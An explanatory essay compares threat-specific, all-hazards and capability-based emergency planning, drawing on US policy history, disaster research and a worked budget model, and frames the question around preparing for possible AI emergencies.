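# Planning for a named threat, for all hazards, or by capability: which prepares better for surprise, and what it means for AI emergencies

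## What is the difference between planning for a threat, for all hazards and by capability?

Emergency planning means deciding, before a disaster, who will do what, with which people and supplies, and on whose orders. Cities, hospitals, armies and national governments all do it with limited money and attention, and the next emergency may not resemble the last. Threat-specific planning means preparing for one named event or scenario, with its own plan, equipment and training. All-hazards planning means keeping one common plan and one organisation for every emergency, with additions for hazards that need special treatment. Capability-based planning means deciding what an organisation must be able to do across many scenarios, then measuring and closing the gaps in what it can do now.

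Governments and AI companies now face the same choice. They are only beginning to plan for emergencies that AI systems might cause or worsen, up to a loss of control. In a loss of control, an AI system operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is very hard or impossible. Planners have little history to draw on, and experts disagree about how likely these events are and even about which ones to plan for, a condition known as deep uncertainty. Most of the evidence on how to prepare comes from older, more familiar emergencies, and the three approaches are easiest to see in one of those.

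### One city, three ways to prepare

A city's waterworks might keep chlorine in large tanks to disinfect the water supply. Chlorine gas is poisonous and heavier than air, so a leak stays close to the ground and collects in basements.

Threat-specific planners start with the tanks. They model how far the gas would drift in the prevailing wind, mark the streets within reach, buy detectors and breathing apparatus, and teach staff at the nearest hospital to treat damaged lungs. They also write instructions telling residents to go indoors and upstairs, shut the windows and turn off the ventilation. This is probably the best preparation the city could have for a leak from those tanks, but the city then needs another plan of the same kind for river flooding, another for a heatwave, and one for each other threat on its list.

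All-hazards planners start with the tasks that most emergencies share. Somebody has to notice what has happened, take charge, warn people, and move or shelter them. The city writes down how it will do these things once, then puts the facts specific to chlorine, such as the rule about going upstairs, in a chemical annex of a few pages.

Capability-based planners ask how much the city can do. A capability is a defined task that an organisation can carry out to a stated standard, so "evacuation" alone does not count as one. Suppose the planners consider a range of scenarios, including the chlorine leak, and conclude that the city must be able to move 20,000 people out of a district within six hours, including people without cars. If an exercise shows that it can move only 8,000, the planners know the shortfall is 12,000 and can estimate the cost of the extra buses. Under the other two methods,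 this shortfall can go unnoticed, because a plan may name the official who orders the evacuation and the route without anyone having counted the vehicles.

The city's generic capacity consists of the people, stocks, communications and authority that are useful in almost any emergency. It includes surge capacity, the ability to expand staff, supplies or services quickly beyond normal levels, as when a hospital calls in off-duty nurses. It also includes decision authority, which means having settled who may order what in an emergency and on what legal basis. Without it, buses sit idle while officials work out who can send them.

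The ability to enter a cloud of chlorine and close a valve, by contrast, is an indispensable capability. It has no substitute, and without it the response to that scenario fails, however good the city's command arrangements are. Much of the disagreement between the approaches is about how often responses depend on a capability like this. If generic capacity meets most of the need in most emergencies, planners can worry less about which threats are on their list. But if responses often depend on one special capability, someone has to identify the need for it beforehand.

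### Two kinds of surprise

A surprise can be a listed event that differs from the plan in ways that matter, or an event of a kind that nobody listed. The approaches work differently for each.

Suppose chlorine escapes at night from a railway tank wagon on the far side of the city from the waterworks, with the wind blowing from an unusual direction. The threat-specific plan is still partly useful, since firefighters have the breathing apparatus and doctors know the treatment. But the marked streets are now the wrong ones, and a driver who follows the rehearsed route may drive into the gas. All-hazards planners have less to change, because their arrangements for warning and evacuation never depended on the waterworks, and the annex still covers the chemistry. Capability-based planners also do well if they tested the evacuation in more than one district.

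Suppose a faulty software update disables ambulance dispatch, pharmacy records and traffic lights on the same morning, in a city where nobody had imagined it. The chlorine plan is almost useless. The all-hazards plan still gives the city a command post, a chain of authority and a way to warn people, but it has no annex for this failure, so staff have to improvise the technical part. Capability-based planning may also leave a gap, because planners derive their list of capabilities from scenarios. If no scenario included failed software, perhaps nobody asked whether dispatchers could work on paper. A longer and more varied set of scenarios makes that omission less likely but cannot rule it out.

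### Where the approaches came from

American civil defence was threat-specific planning on a national scale. After the Second World War the federal government organised it around a Soviet nuclear attack, with sirens, shelters and evacuation schemes. Local officials more often faced other emergencies, such as floods and tornadoes, and during the 1970s the federal government came to accept that they could use civil defence equipment and staff for these too. In 1979 President Carter merged several agencies, including the one for civil defence, into the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA).

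Chas Eby, deputy secretary of Maryland's Department of Emergency Management, writes in the journal Domestic Preparedness that FEMA's creation then shifted attention to floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, and that officials at first learned a specialised protocol for each. The all-hazards approach came later, as they looked for arrangements that would work for a broad range of events. The stages were less distinct than his account suggests, since FEMA was already promoting common functions in the early 1980s, but planning did move from separate protocols towards shared arrangements.

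After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American policy on critical infrastructure, such as power, water and communications, returned to focusing on a single threat, terrorism. *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, traces the change through budget requests. Before the attacks, the Bush administration had requested $2.6 billion for infrastructure protection for 2002. It requested $12.2 billion for 2004, and by then officials had largely redefined the work as counter-terrorism. They also tried to list everything worth protecting in a national database, which grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. The list included petting zoos, and the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found no assurance that it included the truly critical sites. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, an advisory task force called this approach "brittle" because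 defenders could not protect every target and attackers could find ways round the defences. By 2013 President Obama had directed that infrastructure should withstand and recover from "all hazards".

Capability-based planning came from the military. During the Cold War, American planners could size their forces against one known opponent. After the Soviet Union collapsed, they could not name the next enemy with much confidence, and in its 2001 defence review the Pentagon shifted its focus from who might attack to how an attacker might fight. Homeland-security officials borrowed the idea, and in 2011 President Obama made capabilities the basis of national preparedness through Presidential Policy Directive 8.

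### What an all-hazards plan contains

The core document is the base plan. Eric Marble, an emergency management specialist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, explains in *It's Not Broken, Just Misunderstood* (2025) that planners use it to assign responsibilities to organisations and individuals, establish lines of authority, and identify the staff, equipment, facilities and supplies available. The purpose he describes is to help people assemble fast, work out what is going on and coordinate what they have. Functional annexes supplement the base plan, typically covering warning, evacuation, shelter, communications and command. Hazard-specific sections cover what applies only to a chemical leak, an earthquake or an epidemic.

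*Are You Prepared for All Hazards?*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, describes the same division in FEMA's guide for state and local governments. In the article, Lucien Canton, who has written a textbook on the subject, warns that a plan as thick as a phone book may go unread. He recommends that planners concentrate on responsibilities rather than methods and write a simple checklist for each function. This is sensible for the base plan, but a doctor treating a ward of chlorine casualties needs the method, which belongs in the hazard annex.

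All-hazards planning saves work by assuming, as an article in Government Technology states, that most disasters will call for certain core functions, such as warning, evacuation and sheltering, and that officials will handle them in largely the same way each time. But some differences are important. Before a hurricane, officials may have days to move people out of the area. In a chlorine leak they may have minutes, and the right order is often to stay inside. Officials who had rehearsed the common evacuation plan thoroughly but never read the chemical annex could send people outdoors into the gas.

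All-hazards planning requires planners to consider all hazards in a risk analysis, spend their planning time on the ones most likely to affect the community, and build common functions that they can adapt to the unexpected. The name suggests a plan for every hazard, and many emergency managers believe it means that, according to Government Technology. But no jurisdiction has the resources to plan for every hazard, and nobody could foresee them all anyway. Mary Scott Nabers' *White House plan targets stronger infrastructure, disaster preparedness* (2026), a newsletter article for government contractors, still describes all-hazards policy as "preparing for every possible threat".

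All-hazards planning does not eliminate threat-specific planning, as Marble states explicitly. The base plan was never meant to replace the hazard sections. On this description, when the city adopts an all-hazards plan, it keeps its chlorine plan in a shorter form and moves it to the back.

### The American dispute over "all hazards"

On 18 March 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14239, *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*. He wanted states, localities and individuals to take on more of the work. He gave the national security adviser 180 days to recommend how to shift infrastructure policy from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one, and 240 days to recommend how to move preparedness and response policy away from all hazards too. The policies under review include Obama's 2011 directive, which is the official basis of American capability-based planning.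 Trump also ordered a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days and a National Risk Register within 240. The register would quantify natural and malign risks to infrastructure to guide federal budgets and state and private investment.

The Congressional Research Service points out that the order does not explain in detail how a risk-informed approach differs from an all-hazards one. All-hazards planners often already weigh the likelihood of an event, the vulnerability of an asset and the consequences of losing it. The closest thing to a definition in the Service's account is a quoted line from a White House fact sheet about putting "resilience and action over mere information sharing", which is too general to show how the two approaches differ.

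Marble, writing from inside the profession, makes much the same reply. Emergency managers have a standard tool for ranking risks, the Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment, and should be using it to set priorities for investment, training and exercises. He writes that they are already risk-informed "in theory". He is right to qualify the claim, and the administration may still have a point, because the tool's existence does not show that cities spend their money according to it.

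Lawyers have tended to see a bigger change. Wiley Rein's *Trump EO On Preparedness And Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts In Federal Role* (2025) suggests that the new approach, if it succeeds, could allow a more targeted and efficient use of resources. *Alone in the Storm*, a critical article in the Kentucky Law Journal, calls it "a drastic departure from traditional models". Either could prove right about the consequences, particularly for who pays. But as descriptions of planning method, both give too little weight to the fact that all-hazards doctrine requires planners to rank risks.

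Eby also wants to drop the term "all hazards", but for nearly the opposite reason. He finds it too narrow, because emergency managers now help with election security, air quality and humanitarian support, none of which is a hazard in the usual sense. He wants them to become "hazard agnostic" and concentrate on core skills and on what different crises share. His own career gives this argument some support. In 2021 he led a campaign in which Maryland's 13 state-run sites gave more than 1.2 million Covid-19 vaccinations. Running a mass vaccination site is a generic skill, but the campaign also depended on a vaccine, which adaptable management could not have replaced. Eby also complains that all-hazards planners attend only to the consequences of disasters, but in the version that Marble and Government Technology describe, risk analysis comes first.

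The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) was due in mid-June 2025. Trump issued it on 23 June 2026, according to the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026). The strategy declares that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility", and gives as its reason that disasters keep costing taxpayers more. This is weak evidence against a planning method, since costs also rise when storms get worse or more people build in their path. The strategy's objection that existing arrangements suit isolated emergencies rather than systemic disruption, and leave the federal government paying for routine emergencies, is stronger.

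Yet much of what the administration requests is generic capacity, though not labelled as such: reliable stockpiles, mutual aid between states, secure communications, and factories and a workforce that can expand quickly. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2025), published that January under President Biden, called for systems able to withstand "whatever human-caused and natural shocks" the nation might face. The two administrations differ less in what they want to build than their language suggests. Britain's government kept the all-hazards label in its 2025 Resilience Action Plan.

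A real difference could come from the risk register. The White House wants officials to quantify risk from realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". That discipline is reasonable because planners can imagine endless disasters, and money spent on a fanciful one can't be spent on floods. But quantifying a risk requires past data or a good model. Analysts can use past accidents to estimate the risk of a chlorine leak, but they can only guess at the risk of a kind of event that has never happened, and they can't estimate the risk of one that nobody has listed. If budgets follow the register closely, preparation for unlisted events will depend on whatever generic capacity remains elsewhere, and the administration wants states to build and pay for more of that themselves.

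The register was due in November 2025, but the White House's June 2026 strategy still treated it as a future document. Trump's September message mentioned the strategy but not the register, and no public version of the register seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Trump had told officials to publish the strategy but only to coordinate the register's "development", so they may have a draft that the states, cities and companies it is meant to guide cannot see.

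## When should generic capacity beat a detailed plan?

Nobody can list every threat, so a city has to hope that what it builds for the threats on its list will also work for the others. How reasonable that hope is depends on how much emergencies have in common, which sociologists have studied since the 1960s.

### Why unlike disasters make similar demands

In *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972) drew on the Disaster Research Center's studies, begun in 1963, of how communities responded to more than 100 disasters. They sorted the work that responders face into two groups. Agent-generated demands come from the hazard itself, such as a flood or explosion. Responders must warn people, prepare for the impact, search for victims, care for the injured and dead, shelter survivors, restore services, guard against further dangers such as fire, and keep order. Response-generated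 demands come from the effort to cope. Responders must communicate, keep track of what is happening, mobilise and coordinate people and equipment, and settle who has authority.

The case for generic capacity rests mainly on the second group of demands, because they hardly depend on the hazard. Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, cites a Canadian team that counted 346 organisations at a single fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990. Somebody had to coordinate them, and a flood that drew as many organisations would have posed much the same problem.

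Even in the first group, Quarantelli argues, human behaviour varies little between hazards. People believe or ignore a warning for the same reasons whether it concerns a cyclone, a chemical spill or a tsunami. After disasters of all kinds, the less seriously injured tend to get treatment first, while some hospitals stand underused. Officials also make the same mistakes. Many expect panic and hold warnings back until the last minute. Dynes and colleagues found that the usual difficulty is getting people to move at all. Before Hurricane Carla in 1961, more than half a million people left the coasts of Texas and Louisiana, the largest American evacuation up to then. Yet most residents stayed in their own areas, although 52% had more than four days' warning. A city that learns to write a convincing warning can use that skill for any hazard that allows time for one.

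Quarantelli concluded that planning should be generic first, under one coordinating organisation, with "special provisions" for needs such as decontaminating an area after a radiation leak. He thought this would cost less and leave fewer gaps and conflicts between plans. It would also help politically, since people worried about floods and people worried about chemicals could lobby together. The differences between disasters that he cared about were how predictable they are, how fast they arrive, how long they last and how far they spread, and these don't match the usual hazard categories. Earthquakes and explosions both tend to strike without warning, for example, while one chemical may burn people and another suffocate them.

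The evidence is thinnest for extreme events. Dynes and colleagues concentrated on natural disasters, left out riots, and set nuclear catastrophe aside as improbable. They advised planners not to dwell on a disaster with 10,000 casualties, because major disasters had recently been killing only about 200 Americans a year. Quarantelli also excluded catastrophes, which he considered as different from disasters as disasters are from everyday emergencies. So there is good evidence, mostly from the United States, that different hazards create similar demands when the event is of moderate size and most organisations still function. Applying that finding to an event that disables the responders or involves an opponent is a much larger extrapolation.

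One of Quarantelli's own examples also shows that a generic habit can do harm. Firefighters learn to reach a fire quickly and start work. If unidentified chemicals are burning, that routine can turn a minor accident into a major one, so the crew should wait until someone identifies the substance. He uses the case to show that disasters differ in kind from daily emergencies, but it shows equally well that responders sometimes need specific knowledge of the hazard.

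This school of research is less settled on decision authority. In 1972 Dynes and colleagues wrote that coordination was impossible without some system of control and authority. By 1994 Quarantelli thought that planners worried more than responders about who was in charge, because responders work out new arrangements as they go. His view is believable when dozens of organisations can each do something useful at once, but less so when the response depends on a single drastic order, such as cutting off a district's electricity, that nobody is sure they have the authority to give.

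### Wildavsky on anticipation and resilience

The Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky came to a similar view. On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote a letter to *American Scientist* about what the accident did and did not prove. The letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), contrasts anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with surprises once they have happened and recovering from them.

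He argues that each danger a society guards against uses up money and attention that it could have kept in reserve, and that the dangers that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. A society that tries to guard against them all may have fewer accidents. But a danger it misses is more likely to be catastrophic, because the society has already used the resources it would need to recover.

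Wildavsky argued that relying on resilience alone would overload the capacity to respond, so society should guard against the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they came. His book *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops this into a general theory in which resilience is usually the better strategy, although society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Anticipation works when people can predict the danger and know an effective remedy, as when they vaccinate children against measles. When either is missing, he leans towards keeping resources that people can put to many uses.

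It also matters whether recovery is possible. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, describe a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause catastrophe, where people would have to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". This is an important limit on the theory, because resilience depends on learning from errors, which is impossible if no one is left in a position to try again. People often recommend resilience for the threats Seth Baum discusses in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (2015), but he thinks it suits some of them poorly, including a superintelligent AI far more powerful than humanity. He also doubts that many threats are completely unknown. The Venetians had never heard of bacteria when the Black Death arrived, but they knew that something was spreading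 the disease.

Anticipation and resilience do not correspond exactly to specific and generic planning. A suit that protects against chlorine helps firefighters cope after a leak, which is resilience in Wildavsky's sense, but it is useless in a flood. His argument favours generic capacity only so far as people can turn money, stocks and general skill into what the emergency requires before it is too late.

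### Plans that only reassure

A detailed plan may also be worthless in the emergency it was written for. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, describes "fantasy documents", plans that had no chance of working but gave organisations and the public a feeling of order and control. They included the oil industry's plans for cleaning up spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, made before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989. Clarke and Perrow found the same fault in planning for the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial service. Its planners had little or no experience to draw on, and their plans were often wildly unrealistic.

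According to Harrison's *Planning for Contact* (2008), Clarke thinks planners come to write such documents when they see a similarity between an event they know and one they have never faced, and reuse the plan for the familiar one. For example, American officials used their extensive experience with hurricanes to plan for nuclear war.

Clarke's criticism is often useful to people who dislike detailed plans, but the hurricane example counts at least as strongly against generic planning. Officials used the same generic reasoning, that "evacuation is evacuation," when they extrapolated from a hurricane to a nuclear attack. Quarantelli lists radioactive fallout among the threats for which the same warnings should work, though that claim rested on far less experience of fallout than of storms.

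Testing is the obvious protection for either sort of plan. Quarantelli wanted officials to treat planning as a continuing process of meetings, drills and mutual-aid agreements, and warned that those who focus on writing the plan neglect the rest. Dynes and colleagues thought an out-of-date plan could be worse than none because it gives an illusion of readiness.

### What nobody can improvise

Ordinary people can improvise a great deal. After a tornado struck the Flint-Beecher area of Michigan in 1953, Dynes and colleagues report, residents brought between two-thirds and three-quarters of the 927 casualties to hospital within three or four hours, with almost no help from formal organisations. But the researchers make an exception for problems that require special equipment or highly specialised skills. Neighbours can carry an injured man out of a wrecked house, but they would need breathing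 apparatus and some training in its use to carry him out of a chlorine cloud.

Health planners generally accept this exception. *A narrative literature review to inform the development of a health threats preparedness framework in Ireland* (2025) concludes that many elements of preparedness are common to all hazards, but chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents also need specific preparation. According to *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (2012), Israeli hospitals use the same principles for every hazard and change only the components that a particular hazard requires, such as isolation rooms or decontamination.

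*Hazard-specific plans*, a teaching page from Charles Sturt University in Australia, gives three grounds for writing a separate plan for a hazard: it makes unusually complex organisational demands, it involves many organisations that do not normally handle emergencies, or experts understand it well enough to plan in detail. The third is close to Wildavsky's test for anticipation. But a danger can meet the first two grounds and not the third, if it needs elaborate arrangements among organisations unused to emergencies and nobody understands it well enough to say what those arrangements should be.

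Vagueness is another weakness of generic plans. An exercise can show that a city failed to move 20,000 people in six hours, but not that it failed to "coordinate evacuation as appropriate", since almost anything officials did would count. *Reassessing the Effectiveness of All-Hazards Planning in Emergency Management* (Gregory, 2015), a student paper, collects several related complaints. Some organisations write all-hazards plans that are too ambiguous to use. Leaders may feel safe knowing only that they have an "all-hazards" plan. Standard American practice also puts one incident commander in charge, and a commander who has trained only for storms may not know what to do in a terrorist attack.

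Defenders reply that this describes bad all-hazards planning. In a 2004 article republished by Risk and Resilience Hub, William Waugh insists that proper all-hazards plans are adaptable. He feared that local managers would lose the ability to deal with floods and earthquakes as money shifted to counter-terrorism. His reply is fair, but adaptability is hard to test, and a city that has prepared for nothing in particular can call its plan adaptable as easily as one that has prepared well.

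### The "top hazards" proposal

In 2020 Moran Bodas, Thomas Kirsch and Kobi Peleg, who study disaster medicine, proposed replacing the all-hazards approach with a "top hazards" approach. Each country or region would rank the hazards it faces and prepare mainly for the few at the top, instead of assuming that general arrangements would cover everything. After the pandemic began, Peleg, Bodas and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning* that a growing literature finds the all-hazards approach flawed and "suboptimal in promoting disaster readiness".

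Doctrine already tells all-hazards planners to rank their risks, so the two camps differ over how much of the budget should follow that ranking. *Perennial disaster patterns in Central Europe since 2000* (2025), which examines two decades of disasters, draws on both approaches. It recommends that hospitals give priority to extreme temperatures, floods and storms, which is a top-hazards list, but it also cites Quarantelli with approval and recommends that hospitals be able to adapt quickly to other events.

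The pandemic also produced evidence against planning for one hazard at a time. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) describes disaster agencies in India, Japan and the Philippines that had prepared for hazards separately and had not fully included disease. Their evacuation centres ran short of tents, masks and partitions when people needed both shelter and distance from one another. Planners who rank hazards separately can miss a combination of them, even when each hazard is on the list. But masks and partitions are fairly specific items, and a generic plan that never considered infection would probably have left them out too.

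### An illustrative budget

An example with invented numbers can show what each side has to believe. Suppose a city has six units to spend. Each unit spent on generic capacity removes 5% of the loss in any emergency. Each unit spent on a specific threat removes 15% of the loss in that scenario and nothing in any other. Suppose also that one emergency will occur, and that every emergency would do the same damage to an unprepared city.

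| How the city spends its six units | Loss removed in each listed scenario | Loss removed in an unlisted emergency |
|---|---|---|
| All on generic capacity | 30% | 30% |
| All on one scenario | 90% | 0% |
| Split between two scenarios | 45% | 0% |
| Split among three | 30% | 0% |
| Split among six | 15% | 0% |

If the chosen scenario has probability *p*, specific spending removes 90*p*% of the loss on average. That beats the generic 30% only when *p* is above 1/3.

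Listing more threats does not fix the specific approach, because each threat then gets less money. Money split evenly over *n* threats removes 90/*n*% in each. If the list includes the emergency that happens with probability *q*, the average is 90*q*/*n*%, which beats 30% only when *n* is less than 3*q*. A list of two therefore needs a better than two-thirds chance of including that emergency, and a list of three can at best tie.

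The 3 in that rule is the ratio between 15% and 5%, and its size is the main disagreement between the top-hazards camp and Quarantelli. If a generic unit removed only 2.5%, planning for a list of five threats would do better, provided the list included the emergency that occurred more than five times in six. Someone who thinks responses depend on specialised equipment will expect a higher ratio than someone impressed by the 346 organisations at Nanticoke.

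When some scenarios would do more damage than others, the choice depends on each scenario's share of the expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by its damage, divided by the total for all scenarios. A scenario with a 5% chance and ten times the usual damage accounts for about 34% of the expected loss, which is just enough to justify spending everything on it. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore deserve its own plan. But the calculation requires planners to know both the probability and the relative damage, and it assumes that the specific plan would still work at that scale.

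Against an intelligent opponent, the probabilities depend on the defences. Zhuang and Bier (2007) model a defender who divides money between terrorism and natural disasters, and attackers who adjust their efforts in response. In the six-unit city, an attacker who could see the budget would choose a scenario with no protection. Specific spending on another target would then remove nothing, while generic capacity would still remove 30%. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) compares protecting individual targets with measures that protect many at once, such as intelligence, public health and emergency response. Applied to critical assets in Wisconsin, its model produced allocations that were in some cases substantially better than the historical budget.

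The model has so far assumed that generic capacity always works, which makes it look strong. Suppose instead that in one scenario it achieves nothing without an indispensable item, like the breathing apparatus, that costs two units and removes no loss by itself. If the city buys the item, it has four units left for generic capacity and removes 20% of the loss in every scenario. If it does not, it removes 0% in the scenario that requires the item and 30% in all others.

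On average, buying is better when 20 exceeds 30(1 − *p*), so the threshold is again a probability of 1/3. A city that cares most about its worst result should buy the item whatever the probability, since 20% is better than nothing. Cheaper items have a lower threshold. An item that costs half a unit is worth buying on average if its scenario's probability is above 1/12, so cheap indispensable items are often good purchases even for unlikely events. But the worst-case rule cannot justify buying every indispensable item. If three scenarios each needed a different two-unit item, a city that bought all three would have no generic capacity left for the items to support.

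The item's lead time (how long it takes to obtain) may matter more than its price. A city with four days' notice of a hurricane can hire buses, but it cannot train a chemical rescue team while the gas is spreading. Suppose the city can order the two-unit item during the emergency with outside money, and half the loss is still to come when it arrives. Generic capacity then removes 15% of the total loss in that scenario instead of nothing, and buying in advance is better on average only if the scenario's probability is above 2/3. If more than two-thirds of the loss is still to come, waiting is better in every scenario. Planners should therefore secure in advance whatever is both indispensable and slow to obtain, including trained people and legal powers as well as physical supplies.

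In this model each unit does as much good as the last, so the city's best choice tends to be all or nothing. In reality the first hundred suits do more good than the second hundred, which favours a mixture. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) uses a more realistic model to choose which health facilities to protect against flooding and which to evacuate later. With $50 million it gives some protection to about 10% of the exposed facilities, with $300 million to 43–48%, and with $600 million to nearly all. The paper calls this breadth before depth, which seems a little generous, because at $300 million the average protection was already 35–40% of the maximum. If that average covers all exposed facilities, the protected ones had most of the protection they could have. The model also concentrated scarce money on hospitals, where the need was greatest. The study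 divides money among buildings that face a single hazard, which is a different problem from dividing it among hazards.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All the results above on average losses depend on *p*, which nobody knows under deep uncertainty. In *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, Walker (2011) opens by quoting John Maynard Keynes on this difficulty ("We simply do not know") and noting his observation that people must act anyway. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for this situation. A robust plan does acceptably well across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most expected one.

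The method begins with a candidate plan. The people responsible agree on their goals, options and uncertainties, and analysts build a computer model linking these. They run the plan through hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions without first deciding how likely each one is, then search the results for conditions the failures share. If the plan fails mainly when two things go wrong together, the planners can change it to cover that combination, or watch for early signs of it, and test the revised plan the same way. David Groves, Lempert and others did this for a water agency in southern California. The agency's existing plan was most vulnerable when the climate turned drier, imported supplies shrank, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The agency could then discuss whether to prepare for that combination without agreeing on a climate forecast.

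In the six-unit city, such a search would quickly show that the all-generic plan lacks breathing apparatus, because the plan would fail in every run that included a chlorine leak. Officials would also learn that their choice changes when the probability of a leak is 1/3. They may be able to agree that a leak is far less likely than that, even if they cannot agree on a number.

Analysts often compare plans by regret, the gap between what a plan achieves and what the best plan for that future would have achieved. Suppose, leaving out the indispensable item, that the city faces either one named scenario or "something else". All-generic spending removes 30% in the named scenario, where the best plan would remove 90%, so its regret is 60 points. All-specific spending has no regret there but a regret of 30 points elsewhere. Four specific units and two generic ones remove 70% in the named scenario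 and 10% elsewhere, a regret of 20 points either way, which is the smallest possible maximum. A city minimizing its maximum regret would therefore choose this mix, while a city looking only at the worst result would still put everything into generic capacity. But once four or more scenarios could each have a specific plan, all-generic spending also has the smallest maximum regret.

Robust decision making therefore does not always favor generic capacity. It also does not solve the problem of events that nobody listed, because somebody has to choose the uncertainties and build the model. If the model leaves out software failures, planners will learn nothing about them from a thousand runs.

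### Planning by effect or symptom

Planners can take a middle course between one plan for everything and one plan per cause by preparing for the effects of an emergency. Quarantelli compares disaster planning to medicine, where every patient is different but doctors recognise general symptoms and have standard treatments for them. A city can plan for a power cut without knowing whether a storm, a fire or a saboteur will cause it. Hospitals likewise plan some precautions by how a disease spreads, before anyone has identified it.

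Nuclear engineers adopted this approach after Three Mile Island. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but a reading misled the operators into thinking the system was too full, so they cut back the emergency supply. Their procedures required them to identify the type of accident first and then follow the instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong actions. None of the failures was exotic on its own, and *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* uses the accident as an example of a surprise produced by a combination of separate events and practices. American operators now have symptom-based procedures, which direct them to check a short list of essential functions in order of priority, including stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core and keeping the containment building intact. If one of these functions is failing, they act to restore it before they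 know the cause. They still have instructions for particular accidents, which they use when the diagnosis is clear.

In *The All Needs Approach to Emergency Response*, Donahue, Cunnion and colleagues (2012) propose something similar for whole communities. They think both all-hazards and scenario-specific planning have performed badly in practice and left the public dissatisfied. They would start from what the affected people need.

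Planning by symptom still requires knowing which functions are essential, having instruments that show when one is failing, and having a remedy ready. Reactor engineers could draw up a short list of essential functions because they understand reactor physics. Nobody has an equally complete list for a city. The first difficulty in a new kind of emergency may also be that every instrument still reads normal.

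## How do planners turn scenarios into a list of capabilities?

In December 2003, President George W. Bush told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set a measurable national goal for preparedness, covering both terrorist attacks and other disasters. DHS chose capability-based planning as its method, and in 2004 and 2005 American officials tried to write a complete national list of the capabilities needed in an emergency. In this method, planners choose scenarios, work out the consequences of each, list the tasks that somebody would have to perform, and group those tasks into capabilities. They then set a target level for each capability, measure any shortfall, and spend money to close it.

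Once planners have listed the capabilities a city needs, such as warning people and treating the injured, it should hardly matter which imagined disasters they started from. This holds better for some capabilities than for others. On the American list, communications, meaning working radio and data links between responders, is useful in every emergency. Mass prophylaxis, which means giving drugs or vaccines to a large population before people fall ill, is useful mainly against disease, where it can be indispensable.

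### Choosing the scenarios

The Homeland Security Council, which advised the president, wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which were terrorist attacks. *The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005), a report for Congress, summarised the harm the Council projected.

| Scenario | Cause | Projected harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza pandemic | Natural | 87,000 deaths, 300,000 in hospital |
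| Major earthquake | Natural | 1,400 deaths, 100,000 in hospital |
| Category 5 hurricane | Natural | 1,000 deaths, 5,000 in hospital, 1 million evacuated |
| Nuclear bomb | Attack | At least 450,000 evacuated |
| Chlorine tank explosion | Attack | 17,500 deaths, 100,000 in hospital, up to 70,000 evacuated |
| Anthrax sprayed in a city | Attack | 13,000 deaths and injuries |
| Nerve agent | Attack | 6,000 deaths, 350 injuries |
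| Plague | Attack | 2,500 deaths, 7,000 injuries |
| Toxic industrial chemicals | Attack | 350 deaths, 1,000 in hospital, up to 700,000 evacuated |
| Contaminated food | Attack | 300 deaths, 400 in hospital |
| "Dirty bombs" in three cities | Attack | 180 deaths, 20,000 people contaminated in each city |
| Blister agent | Attack | 150 deaths, 70,000 in hospital |
| Homemade bombs | Attack | 100 deaths, 450 in hospital |
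| Foot-and-mouth disease | Attack | No casualties |
| Cyber attack on financial systems | Attack | No casualties |

According to *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Council left out events for which it thought the country already had well-tested responses, and events that would require nothing beyond what another scenario already required. It therefore excluded floods, the most frequent natural disaster in the United States, as well as industrial and transport accidents. Some state and local officials asked whether a set with so many terrorist attacks was a suitable basis for planning. DHS replied that the scenarios had not been ranked by risk and did not need to be, because the aim was to find the smallest set of credible events that would cover the full range of things responders might have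 to do.

This defence is better than it may sound, because planners need varied scenarios to find out which tasks exist, and it doesn't matter much whether those scenarios occur in realistic proportions. A hurricane already brings flooded streets, so a separate flood scenario might not have added any tasks. The other reason for omitting floods, that the country already handled some events well, is weaker because the Council was judging capabilities that nobody had yet measured.

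### From tasks to capabilities

DHS listed the tasks that each scenario would require. For the influenza pandemic, these included providing mass prophylaxis, controlling public information, finding laboratory space and planning for large numbers of dead. After removing duplicates, DHS had a Universal Task List of more than 1,600 tasks. DHS then worked with state and local responders to pick out about 300 critical tasks, those needed to save lives, prevent serious injuries, limit major damage to property or achieve some other essential aim. It grouped these under 36 headings to form the Target Capabilities List, which had 37 in its 2007 edition.

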